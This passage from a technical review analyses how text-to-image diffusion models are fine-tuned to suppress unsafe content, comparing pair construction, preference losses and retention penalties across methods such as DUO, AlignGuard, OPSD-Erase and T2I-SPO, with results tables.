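Repainting also causes a problem in training. The more alike the safe and unsafe images are, the more easily a training step that raises the unsafe image's error also raises the safe image's error. This is one reason to add a separate retention term.

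### Checking the pairs

Edits that should change only the unsafe concept often fail. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe part of each image, and the editing model FLUX Kontext attempted each edit four times. In an automatic check, 72% of the edits failed to change the right things. If the four attempts were independent, about 73% of the images would get at least one good edit, but the true share is probably lower because a difficult image is likely to fail repeatedly. The final benchmark has 1,510 pairs.

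The unsafe image in a pair may also contain nothing unsafe. The classifiers behind IP flagged only about half of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for CoProV2's unsafe test prompts. A broader classifier in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* flagged 86% of CoProV2's unsafe images, though it also flagged 12.5% of COCO's everyday images. Between a seventh and a half of the "unsafe" images may therefore be harmless. If CoProV2's training pairs are similar, many of them compare two harmless images, and the loss pushes the model away from incidental differences, such as a frown or a dark street. Liu and his co-authors describe no step that removes such pairs.

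Editing can introduce a consistent difference between the safe and unsafe images. In both DUO and LibraAlign-HF, the safe image is always the edited one, so any smoothing or odd texture left by the editor becomes part of what the loss rewards. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that answer questions about images, includes both safe images edited to be unsafe and unsafe images edited to be safe, so a model can't tell the two sides apart by signs of editing. The same precaution should work for image generators, although it requires deliberately creating more unsafe images.

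### Using a refusal as the preferred image

Language models usually respond to an unsafe request by refusing in words. Liu and colleagues tested two visual equivalents on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was a plain black image, and the other was the unsafe image with a warning sign on top.

| Preferred image for unsafe prompts | IP (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
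|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

The black image did badly on every measure. It shares nothing with the unsafe image, so the loss pushes the model away from the man, the coat and the wall as much as from the blood. FID rose by almost 16 points, more than three times the increase from the alignment term alone with paired safe images.

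The warning sign preserved quality slightly better than the paired safe image did. With the sign, the two images in each pair differ only in the sign and what it covers, so the loss puts little pressure on the model to change anything else. But unsafe content still visible around the sign appears in both images and largely cancels, so the model learns to add a sign more than to stop drawing blood. This weaker suppression would explain why IP was more than twice as high with the sign.

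Liu and his co-authors conclude that the paired safe image performs significantly better, which is true of suppression but not of FID or CLIPScore. The warning sign leads on those two measures by only 0.95 and 0.73 points, which could be noise, since changing a minor setting in the merging step moved CLIPScore by about a point. It is unclear whether they replaced the safe image in the contrastive term as well, but they describe the refusal images as preferred outputs for unsafe inputs, which suggests that they changed only the alignment term.

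A user who asks for a battlefield and gets a harmless substitute, such as a picnic, may conclude that the model is bad at following prompts and keep trying. A warning sign makes the refusal obvious. But if the model mistakes a safe prompt for an unsafe one, a sign ruins the picture, while a substitute may still be usable.

A substitute can also be offensive. One of the unsafe prompts in the AlignGuard supplement describes bleeding people in a concentration camp, and a cheerful version of that scene would arguably be worse than no picture. A hosted service can block the request and explain why, but the developer of an open model can't rely on such a filter. IP, FID and CLIPScore are weak evidence of which response people would prefer, so a developer would need to ask people directly.

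SafeGen, which Park et al. discuss as parallel work, trains the model to produce blurred versions of unsafe images. This is a middle ground between refusing and substituting a safe image, because a blurred image keeps the layout but makes it clear that something is missing. Park et al. warn that training directly on blurred images could harm the model's ability to generate sharp ones.

### How many pairs training needs

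The results of the two experiments on the amount of data seem to conflict. Park and colleagues trained DUO to suppress nudity with between 1 and 1,024 pairs and tested it with Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts that get past safety training. Adding pairs improved the defence up to 64 pairs, after which the trade-off between suppression and retention hardly changed. Runs with four random seeds gave similar results, so the plateau is less likely to be due to chance.

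Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on different amounts of CoProV2 and got the best results with all of it. The numbers of pairs below are based on the assumption that they sampled from the training portion.

| Share of the data | Approximate pairs | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,570 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 3,920 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 7,850 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 15,690 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

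CLIPScore stayed flat as the data grew from 10% to 50% of the full set, then rose by five points with the full set. Liu and his co-authors don't explain the jump. Some other difference between the full run and the rest, such as the training settings or the way they merged the adapters, is a more likely explanation than overfitting. If every run had the same number of training steps, the model saw each pair ten times as often with 10% of the data as with all of it, which could cause overfitting. But overfitting should have eased gradually, so CLIPScore should have been higher at 50% than at 10%. Because the runs may have differed in more than dataset size, the table is weak evidence that retention needs a large dataset.

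DUO and AlignGuard differ less in number of training pairs than it appears, because CoProV2 covers far more concepts. Its 15,690 pairs work out to about 22 per concept, fewer than the 64 at which DUO levelled off. DUO may also have levelled off because its prompts were narrow, since later pairs add little if every unsafe image comes from the word "naked". More varied pairs might have kept improving the results, and violence, which Park and his co-authors found harder to suppress, might need more of them. A developer would probably gain more from covering new situations than from making more pairs of the same kind.

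### Pairs for autoregressive generators

Some image generators are autoregressive, like language models. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predict the tokens one at a time. The probability of an image is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so DPO can use real likelihoods instead of denoising errors.

*VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs for LlamaGen, an autoregressive model. LlamaGen first generates images of the unsafe concept. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then captions each image and removes the unsafe parts of the caption, and LlamaGen generates a new image from the remaining text. For the bleeding man, the caption could mention the coat, the wall and the darkness even if the original prompt did not. The new image would still have a different face and layout, but it would match the original more closely than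 one generated from a rewritten prompt.

Han and his co-authors chose this approach partly because they also wanted to erase artists' styles. They argue that DUO's edits work for local changes but can't fully remove a style, which affects every part of a picture. Their argument is plausible, but their published comparisons don't include DUO.

They made 800 pairs per category and changed DPO in two ways. Averaging the log-likelihood over an image's tokens instead of summing it prevented the training collapse they saw with the ordinary loss. Randomly dropping words from the prompt makes the model rely more on the difference between the images than on particular wording.

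On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 269 nude body parts in the original LlamaGen's images and 46 after VCE training, a reduction of 82.9%. CRE, which edits the outputs of the attention layers, left 47, but 34 of those were exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. On FLUX.1-dev, VCE reduced the count from 605 to 190.

To test how much the preferred image matters for retention, Han and his co-authors ran an ablation that replaced their safe images with pictures generated from an empty prompt, which are unrelated to the unsafe ones. They then used a CLIP score to measure how well the model's pictures in other artists' styles matched their prompts.

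| Artist erased | Original model | Empty-prompt images | Captioned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 28.34 | 24.58 | 26.85 |
| Andy Warhol | 27.37 | 25.18 | 26.92 |

Captioned pairs prevented about 60% of the loss for Rembrandt and about 80% for Warhol. In one example with the empty-prompt images, a request for a Rembrandt painting of a couple embracing no longer produced the couple. For Rembrandt, however, the empty-prompt images erased the style more thoroughly than the captioned pairs did.

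The object-removal experiments used a simpler procedure, and their results were uneven. Han and his co-authors skipped the captions and generated every preferred image from the prompt "a picture". When they removed cars, cats or deer, a classifier still recognised the other four kinds of object in at least 93% of the model's images. When they removed dogs or horses, this fell to 64% and 62%. Part of the reason may be that the preferred images were unrelated to the images they were paired with, so each pair differed in far more than the object being removed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure worked well for cats.

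### Preferences that vary by user

All of these datasets rank the safe image above the unsafe one for an unsafe prompt. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reverses that ranking for users who allow the content.

The accompanying dataset, Sage, has 44,100 pairs and 1,000 simulated users. Each user has an age, gender, religion, and physical and mental health conditions. GPT-4.1-mini uses these to predict which kinds of content the user would ban or allow. The same model writes the unsafe prompts and rewrites them into safe ones, with instructions to keep the layout, background and style. FLUX.1-dev draws the images. Quality matters for both the safe and unsafe images, because the unsafe one is sometimes preferred. In a test on 500 unsafe prompts, 91% of FLUX's images contained unsafe content, compared with 78% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

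Three human experts reviewed 300 of the pairs to check whether the unsafe image showed the concept and whether the rewritten prompt removed it while keeping the context. Their judgments agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

To use the pairs, the researchers freeze the image generator and add an adapter to its cross-attention layers. The adapter receives a vector of 4,096 numbers that summarises the user. An image passes the main test if it contains nothing the user has banned and still clearly shows any allowed content the prompt requested. On SDXL, 68.42% of images passed, compared with 57.15% for the best alternative, which combined AlignGuard with a language model that rewrote each prompt for the user. For users who were not in the training data, the pass rates were 65.18% and 54.40%.

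The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. When the researchers retrained AlignGuard on Sage, it reduced SDXL's IP on CoProV2's prompts only from 0.48 to 0.45, whereas Liu et al. reported a drop from 0.49 to 0.09. If the retrained version received the users' conflicting preferences without any information about the users, they would have partly cancelled out. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the prompts, guessed the preferences and judged the results, although it agreed with human experts on 84% of 120 test cases.

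The model also suppresses some content that permissive settings allow. For a simulated user who bans only non-consensual content, SDXL's IP on Sage prompts fell from 0.58 to 0.39. For the strictest profile, a five-year-old, it fell to 0.10, and CLIPScore on COCO captions dropped from 36.04 to 34.30. There is still some loss on harmless requests, and it is larger for users with stricter settings.

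Using people's religion or health to guess what they want to see also invites stereotyping. The researchers recommend that real systems let users set their own limits, above a fixed minimum that blocks material such as child sexual abuse images for everyone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 38% with personal details, 51% with explicit lists of banned and allowed content, and 64% with both. In an open model, the minimum would have to be in the generator's own weights, because anyone could choose the most permissive profile or remove the adapter.

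## Matching the original model's outputs on content to be kept

The contrastive term ranks one image above another, but it doesn't specify exactly what the model should produce for a harmless request. A more direct approach is to penalise any difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the reference model's wherever nothing should change. Deciding where to apply this penalty is hard because safe and unsafe pictures share most of their features, and a penalty in the wrong place protects the content the developer wants to remove.

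### DUO's penalty at pure noise

Park and colleagues met this problem with DUO, which trains on unsafe images and repainted safe versions of them. DPO's KL penalty alone preserved too little, probably in part because it acts only through the training pairs and only under unsafe prompts, so they added a second penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DUO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_1) - \hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_1) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

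The first part is the usual preference for the safe image. The second is the squared difference between the two models' predictions on pure noise $x_1$, weighted by $\lambda$.

The penalty applies only at pure noise, which contains no body for the reference model to restore. In a half-noised picture of a naked woman, her body is still visible, and the reference model's prediction would restore it. Matching that prediction would preserve the nudity along with everything else, so the penalty would work against the preference loss.

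Matching the models at the first sampling step is still useful, because that step sets the broad layout and colours. The sampler estimates the clean image as $(x_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$, which multiplies any difference between two noise predictions by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. Stable Diffusion's usual schedule stops just short of pure noise, with $\alpha_t$ at about 0.07, so the factor is about 15. A small change in the prediction at this step can therefore alter the whole picture. But the penalty does not constrain the later steps, where the model draws faces, hands and textures.

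Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, reuse the penalty with an empty prompt. Guidance makes this choice somewhat more useful, because the sampler then uses the empty-prompt prediction in generating images for every prompt. At a guidance strength of 7.5, it subtracts 6.5 times the prediction without the prompt from 7.5 times the prediction with it.

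### The trade-off curve

In Park and colleagues' experiments with $\beta$ on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO reached a defence rate of about 90% on nudity with little damage to unrelated images. But when $\beta$ gets too low, the defence rate improves only slightly while image quality collapses. Developers who tracked only the defence rate would miss the collapse, so they need to find where it begins for each model and concept before choosing $\beta$.

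DUO also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which predicts a velocity. On that model's straight path from noise to image, a difference between two velocity predictions at pure noise becomes an equally large difference in the estimated clean image, without the factor of 15 that applies to Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the developer applies the penalty to the velocity, the penalty for the same change in the estimated image would therefore be about 225 times as large, so a $\lambda$ that suits Stable Diffusion 1.4 could be far too strong for a flow-matching model.

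### Does the penalty help?

Park and colleagues' own ablation favoured keeping the penalty, and an outside comparison gives a better idea of the size of its effect. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained several preference methods on the same SDEdit pairs. They used distilled models, which other developers had trained to produce an image in a few steps instead of dozens. The defence rate below is the reduction in exposed body parts that NudeNet detected across six sets of prompts. The LPIPS scores are for harmless prompts.

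| Method | DreamShaper V8: defence rate | DreamShaper V8: LPIPS | SD-Turbo: defence rate | SD-Turbo: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 91.7% | 0.077 | 93.2% | 0.157 |
| DUO | 90.4% | 0.054 | 88.8% | 0.084 |
| AlignGuard | 93.0% | 0.101 | 98.2% | 0.137 |
| CePU (Patel and colleagues) | 95.8% | 0.083 | 99.3% | 0.079 |

DUO is essentially Diffusion-DPO plus the penalty, so comparing the first two rows is close to an ablation of the penalty. The penalty reduced the change to harmless images by 29% on DreamShaper and 47% on SD-Turbo, but it also lowered suppression by 1.3 and 4.3 points, respectively. Some of that gain may come from moving along the same trade-off curve, since a higher $\beta$ also preserves more and suppresses less.

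AlignGuard adds the contrastive term instead. It suppressed unsafe content more than Diffusion-DPO did on both models, which fits the improvement in suppression that Liu and colleagues found in their ablation. But it changed harmless images more than Diffusion-DPO did on DreamShaper, and changed them only slightly less on SD-Turbo. On this evidence, the contrastive term preserves harmless images less reliably than DUO's penalty does.

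By contrast, AlignGuard preserved other faces better than DUO in tests of erasing celebrities. Patel and colleagues removed Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper V8 and used a face detector to check whether the model could still draw other celebrities. The detector recognised them in 68% of the original model's images, 33% of AlignGuard's and 26% of DUO's. When they removed Brad Pitt, the figures were 47% for AlignGuard and 28% for DUO. AlignGuard also preserved other faces better on an older version of DreamShaper, but there it left the erased person recognisable more often than DUO did. AlignGuard's contrastive term trains on images at every noise level, including those at which faces take shape, whereas DUO's penalty acts before a face has formed. That would explain the difference, but no experiment isolates this effect.

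Both methods were also used outside their usual setting. Some distilled models combine the noisy input and the network's prediction differently, and Patel and colleagues argue that the denoising error therefore no longer approximates likelihood well. The methods could rank differently on an ordinary diffusion model.

Chatthee and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attack that optimises the prompt brought nudity back in 1% of attempts against DUO, compared with 79% against UCE and 69% against ESD. They measured damage with CMMD, which, like FID, is a distance between two sets of images, so lower is better. On COCO captions, DUO scored 6.44, UCE 4.05 and ESD 13.94. They say DUO significantly compromises preservation, which seems harsh given that STEREO, the other highly robust method in the comparison, scored 139.47. Their own method scored 1.43, but the attack succeeded against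 it 20% of the time.

Their more serious criticism is that DUO raises the denoising error on the unsafe concept without requiring the model to draw something else, so the result can be a degraded image of the same thing. DUO had a worse trade-off than their method for celebrities, artists' styles and cartoon characters, and about the same for nudity. A penalty at pure noise can't correct this, because it doesn't specify what should replace the concept.

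Chatthee and colleagues also ran an ablation that removed both DUO's penalty and a loss that keeps the text features of a general replacement word unchanged. The model then preserved related concepts clearly less well, but it's unclear from this experiment how much of the decline came from removing DUO's penalty.

### Restricting the prompt instead of the noise level

DUO avoids protecting unsafe features by restricting the noise level. A developer can instead restrict the prompt and match the reference model at every noise level, as long as the prompt and image are both safe. CePU, the method in the last row of the table, does this. Let $f$ be a model's estimate of the clean image, and let $s$ be a slightly lower noise level than $t$. Its retention term is

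$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x^S_t, p^S) - f_{\text{ref}}(x^S_s, p^S) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The two models receive the same safe image with different amounts of the same noise. A model that generates in a few steps should produce nearly the same output at both noise levels, so the term preserves this consistency as well as the image. For an ordinary diffusion model, a developer could use the same noise level for both models.

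When Patel and colleagues increased the weight of this term, harmless images changed less, but suppression weakened. They settled on 100 for celebrities and 10 for nudity. The lower weight for nudity makes sense if the safe images in those pairs show clothed people in the same poses, because preserving the model's original predictions on such images also preserves much of what it needs to draw nudes.

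CePU both replaces the preference loss and adds the retention term, so its lead in the table doesn't measure the effect of the retention term alone. On DreamShaper, its suppression was stronger than DUO's, but it also changed harmless images more.

### OPSD-Erase: training on the model's own path

All of these methods add noise to finished images or start from fresh noise. During generation, however, the model works on its own partly finished images. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so a small early error gives the next step an input slightly unlike anything in training, and the errors can build up. OPSD-Erase, which Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026, trains the model on these intermediate images.

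During training, the current model generates an image from noise and a prompt in ten steps, and the training program stores the picture at each step. For each stored picture, the program compares the current model's next step with the one the frozen reference model would take. Researchers call this on-policy training because the examples come from the current version of the model being trained. It is also a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another, though here both are versions of the same model.

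Two kinds of prompt enter the training. An unsafe prompt $p^U$ has a matching safe prompt $p^S$, and the model learns to respond to $p^U$ as the reference model responds to $p^S$. An anchor prompt $p^A$ has nothing to do with the unsafe concept, and the model learns to respond to it exactly as before. If $\mu(x_j, p)$ is the slightly cleaner picture that one sampling step produces from $x_j$, the objective is

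$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p^U}\Big[\sum_j \tfrac12 \lVert \mu_\theta(x_j, p^U) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_j, p^S) \rVert_2^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p^A}\Big[\sum_j \tfrac12 \lVert \mu_\theta(x_j, p^A) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_j, p^A) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The images $x_j$ in each sum come from the trained model's own run under the corresponding prompt. Training treats them as fixed, so it corrects each step separately and does not backpropagate through the whole run.

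The squared difference comes from the KL divergence. As in Diffusion-DPO, the two models' sampling steps are Gaussians with the same variance $s^2$, so the divergence between them is $\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 / 2s^2$. Most samplers for open models add no noise, which would make the denominator zero, so Zheng and colleagues drop the variance and keep the squared distance.

For a diffusion model with the common DDIM sampler, this reduces to a comparison of noise predictions. With $\alpha, \sigma$ for the current step and $\alpha', \sigma'$ for the next,

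$$\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} = \left(\sigma' - \frac{\alpha'\sigma}{\alpha}\right)\left(\hat\epsilon_\theta - \hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The anchor term is therefore DUO's penalty with a weight for each noise level. It applies along the whole path, which is possible because an anchor prompt shouldn't lead to unsafe features.

In practice, Zheng and colleagues use no separate $\lambda$. They mix unsafe and anchor prompts one to one, and this ratio determines how strongly training preserves harmless behaviour. The safe prompt changes only the subject of the unsafe one, replacing an unclothed person with a clothed one or a violent scene with a peaceful one. The anchors are short, ordinary prompts such as "a teapot on a table" or "a violin in a room". The method needs no image pairs, and training changes only the LoRA adapters on the attention layers.

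### Measuring mismatch along the path

To check whether the problem with other methods really lies in the sampling path, Zheng and colleagues took two measurements at each step of generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both start from the same noise and unsafe prompt:

$$d_j = \frac1n \lVert x_j - x_j^{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e_j = \frac1n \lVert \mu_\theta(x_j, p^U) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_j, p^S) \rVert_2^2$$

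Here $n$ is the number of values in the compressed image, $d_j$ is the distance between the edited model's image and the one the original model would have at that point, and $e_j$ is the mismatch between the edited model's next step and the safe step.

Concept Ablation, which trains on a fixed set of pictures from the original model, had a fairly small mismatch while its path stayed near the original one, but the mismatch grew as the path moved away. The mismatch for UCE and SPM did not grow with distance, but it was substantial throughout. OPSD-Erase's mismatch stayed low at every distance.

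The low score for OPSD-Erase is expected, because it is trained to reduce $e_j$ and the other three methods are not. The rising error for Concept Ablation is better evidence, because that method also trains the model to copy the original's response to a safer prompt. The rise suggests that the effects of training on the original model's pictures don't fully carry over to the edited model's pictures. A cleaner test would run the OPSD-Erase loss on a fixed set of pictures and change nothing else. The measurement covers only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show whether on-policy training helps retention.

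### Safety and quality results

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a newer flow-matching model, to stop producing sexual content. The table gives the share of images flagged by NudeNet before and after this training. Every prompt set except I2P contains prompts optimised to get past safeguards.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 34.69% → 0.54% | 10.63% → 1.07% |
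| MMA | 79.00% → 0.60% | 42.30% → 0.00% |
| P4D | 83.44% → 1.99% | 46.36% → 0.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.49% → 0.00% | 41.77% → 1.27% |
| UnlearnDiff | 57.75% → 0.00% | 17.61% → 2.81% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, quality barely changed, with FID going from 27.18 to 27.23 and CLIPScore from 30.97 to 30.79. The lead over the best competitor, TRCE, was narrow, and some of the baseline figures follow an earlier paper's protocol. TRCE, a 2025 method that does not train on the model's own path, left between 0.7% and 2% of images flagged on each of the five sets, with an FID of 26.89 and a CLIPScore of 30.71. On-policy training may therefore not be necessary for strong results on this model.

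A harder test covered all seven I2P categories, including violence, hate and self-harm. The share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that were flagged fell from 35.6% to 4.0%, and FID rose to 28.73. For Z-Image, the baseline was a version of ESD that Zheng and colleagues adapted to the model.

| Z-Image | Flagged | GenEval | DPG-Bench | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 61.21 | 86.31 | 28.51 |
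| Adapted ESD | 1.3% | 14.48 | 81.21 | 20.74 |
| OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.23 | 86.72 | 27.81 |

The adapted ESD looks safer only because the model has stopped following prompts. OPSD-Erase kept the model usable, but "close to the unedited model" is a generous description, because its score fell by about a tenth on GenEval, which tests whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Its score did not fall on DPG-Bench, which uses long descriptions.

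Part of the drop in GenEval may be due to chance. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects from Z-Image one after another, replacing each with something else. After the first erasure, which replaced cats with dogs, GenEval was 57.48. After all ten, it was 61.58, slightly above the original model's score. The nine later edits are unlikely to have repaired the model, so differences of about four points are probably weak evidence of damage.

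In the same experiments, all ten objects disappeared completely, whether the model learned the replacements together or in sequence, and later edits did not bring back objects removed earlier. In the cat experiment, training used only English prompts, but the model drew a cat for just 0.5% of reworded test prompts, half of which were in Chinese, compared with 52% for the adapted ESD. However, everyday objects with an obvious substitute are easier to specify than "violence", and the choice of substitute matters because the model will draw whatever the safe prompt describes.

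The main practical drawback is the computation needed for generation. A single prompt takes ten predictions to produce the path, ten more from the trained model and ten from the reference model, plus extra ones for guidance, while AlignGuard needs eight predictions for a pair of images. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and they also exclude attacks through image editing or other inputs besides text.

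Their experiments include no run without anchor prompts, so the effect of the retention term itself has to come from elsewhere.

### When anchor prompts overlap with the unsafe concept

*FlowErase-OPD*, published three months earlier, reports that ablation for a similar method. The method combines twelve models, each trained to erase one concept, into a single LoRA adapter for FLUX.1 Schnell. The adapter also learns from the original model on everyday COCO captions, with words linked to the erased concepts filtered out. The first column below gives the number of exposed body parts still present in images generated from the I2P prompts, as a share of the original model's 602.

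| Training | Nudity remaining | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 43.55 | 31.22 |
| No anchor captions | 11.29% | 45.33 | 30.68 |
| With anchor captions | 32.56% | 41.36 | 32.02 |
| With anchor captions and adaptive control | 10.96% | 42.05 | 31.25 |

Anchor captions restored the quality scores but almost tripled the remaining nudity, probably because COCO is full of people. Removing the word "naked" from a caption about a woman on a beach leaves the woman in it, and training the model to draw her as the original would also preserves much of what it uses to draw nudes. The failure rate for erasing ordinary objects rose only from 4.60% to 5.27%.

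The adaptive control monitors how far each concept still is from being erased. If the worst one is lagging, it uses fewer anchor captions, down to 15% of the training batches. Once all the concepts are under control, it raises that share to as much as 30%. Concepts that are harder to erase also get more training and larger weights. This brought nudity back down and kept most of the improvement in FID, although CLIPScore returned to about the original level.

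With the anchor captions, the fine-tuned model scored better than the original on both FID and CLIPScore, which copying the original model can't explain alone. These metrics therefore measure something besides faithful retention here, and LPIPS against the original images would have tested retention more directly.

OPSD-Erase uses a larger share of anchors, half of all prompts, and still suppresses nudity strongly. Its example anchors, teapots, rabbits and violins, have little in common with nudity, so preserving them does not conflict with suppressing it. However, the model trains on the unsafe prompt with the clothed person as its target, and nothing keeps its response to the clothed-person prompt itself from changing. Requests near the boundary, such as swimmers or surgical scenes, are directly protected only if the developer adds them as anchors, and those anchors are the most likely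 to weaken suppression.

### Absolute and relative targets

The retention terms differ in the target they set and in the prompts they cover.

| Term | Prompt | Starting picture | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO's penalty | Empty, in Chatthee and colleagues' version | Pure noise | The reference model's prediction |
| CePU's retention term | Safe prompt from a training pair | Paired safe image with noise | The reference model's estimate of the clean image |
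| OPSD-Erase anchors | Unrelated safe prompt | The trained model's own path | The reference model's next step |
| AlignGuard's contrastive term | Safe rewrite of an unsafe prompt | Both images in the pair with noise | A wider gap between the two images' errors |

The first three set an absolute target, and the contrastive term sets a relative one. An absolute target is stricter, as the triangle inequality shows. For any noisy picture with true noise $\epsilon$,

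$$\Big|\,\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon \rVert - \lVert \hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}} - \epsilon \rVert\,\Big| \le \lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta - \hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}} \rVert$$

If the fine-tuned model makes the same noise prediction as the original, its denoising error is also the same. The reverse doesn't hold, because many different predictions are equally far from the true noise. A model can therefore keep the same error on a faithful image and still generate something different, which the contrastive term would not detect. The term also doesn't detect damage that raises the errors on both images equally, whereas an absolute penalty on the safe image would.

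But an absolute target also preserves the reference model's faults. If the original model tends to sexualise women in response to harmless prompts, an anchor prompt about a woman at work trains the new model to keep doing so. The contrastive term discourages this, since it ranks the unsafe image lower even when the prompt is safe. A developer could filter the reference model's images and drop any anchor prompt that produces unsafe ones, but that would leave fewer anchors where safe and unsafe requests are hardest to separate.

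The two approaches also cover different prompts, so they could complement each other. Anchors are easy to collect in large numbers because they need no paired image, and they can represent the ordinary requests that CoProV2 leaves out. The contrastive term covers requests that share a setting with unsafe ones. None of these experiments trains a model with both.

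## Rewards that count image quality and prompt fidelity as well as safety

The retention terms described so far are used alongside preferences based only on safety. For an unsafe prompt, the preferred image is always the safe one, even if it is ugly or unrelated to the prompt. Other methods base preferences on image quality and prompt fidelity as well as safety.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate the need for such rewards with Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a painting from about 1510 of a reclining nude goddess. Safety-only training gives no weight to artistic quality, so a user who asks for a similar picture may get a poor image that ignores most of the request.

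### T2I-SPO: scoring the images before ranking them

Their method, T2I-SPO, first appeared in April 2025 under the name SC-DPO. It gives each image $x$ a composite reward for its prompt $c$:

$$R_\lambda(x,c) = R(x,c) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

The quality score $R$ is PickScore, which predicts how much people would like the image and reflects how well it matches the prompt. The safety cost $C$ is higher for more harmful images, and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts.

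The safety cost comes from the model that Ruan and his co-authors trained on LibraAlign-100K's ranked image pairs. GPT-4o ranked each pair by comparing the images on a four-level severity scale and choosing the more harmful one, even when both were on the same level. The cost model, a CLIP image encoder with a small extra layer, learned to reproduce those choices through a Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term pushes costs above zero for harmful images and below zero for safe ones, although the published formula has the wrong sign for this term, presumably a misprint. A third term pulls the costs of all safe images towards a common average. Without it, harmless images received widely varying costs, and the image generator would have learned to avoid imperceptible risks.

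Before training the generator, the program computes $R_\lambda$ for both images in each pair and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then runs ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the new labels.

For example, the image of the bleeding man in the grey coat might have a PickScore of 20.5 and a safety cost of 4, while a repainted version in which he is unhurt might have a PickScore of 19.6 and a safety cost of −5. The bloody image has the higher PickScore partly because it shows what the prompt asked for.

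| $\lambda$ | Bloody image's reward | Repainted image's reward | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.50 | 19.60 | Bloody |
| 0.05 | 20.30 | 19.85 | Bloody |
| 0.10 | 20.10 | 20.10 | Tie |
| 0.15 | 19.90 | 20.35 | Repainted |
| 1 | 16.50 | 24.60 | Repainted |

The label flips at the value of $\lambda$ where the two rewards are equal:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{R(x^U,c) - R(x^S,c)}{C(x^U) - C(x^S)} = \frac{20.5 - 19.6}{4 - (-5)} = 0.1$$

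Only the label enters the DPO loss, so the size of the difference has no effect. The repainted image leads by 0.45 when $\lambda$ is 0.15 and by 8.1 when $\lambda$ is 1, but the pair trains the model in the same way in both cases. T2I-SPO therefore determines which pairs should count as exceptions to the rule that the safe image wins, rather than weighing quality against safety within a pair.

A classical nude could be such an exception. If its PickScore is 1.2 higher than that of a clothed version, and their safety costs are 1 and −4, the clothed version becomes the preferred image only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.24. Ruan and his co-authors set $\lambda$ to 0.15, so the nude would still be preferred. That solves the *Sleeping Venus* problem for a developer who accepts artistic nudity, but if the developer's list of unsafe concepts includes all nudity, the pair trains the model to favor an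 image it should avoid generating.

### What lambda does at the extremes

When $\lambda$ is zero, PickScore alone determines the labels, and the method becomes ordinary preference training with no safety objective. Ruan and his co-authors found that suppression weakened as $\lambda$ fell, and that CLIPScore on COCO captions declined when $\lambda$ was very high.

The decline at high values probably has two causes. First, the safe image wins every harmful–safe pair, even when it is much worse. Second, the labels change for the Pick-a-Pic pairs, in which both images are safe. At a $\lambda$ of 10, a difference of 0.1 in safety cost between two harmless pictures outweighs a PickScore difference of up to 1. The labels then depend on small fluctuations in the cost model, and the generator no longer learns from these pairs which harmless picture is better, so it matters that the cost model gives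 safe images similar costs.

Ruan and co-authors describe the high extreme of $\lambda$ as equivalent to earlier safety-only methods such as AlignGuard and DUO. The equivalence is only approximate, because AlignGuard also trains on safe prompts and DUO applies its penalty at pure noise. But the experiment with $\lambda$ is better evidence for the composite reward than a comparison with those methods would be, because it changes the labels but not the images.

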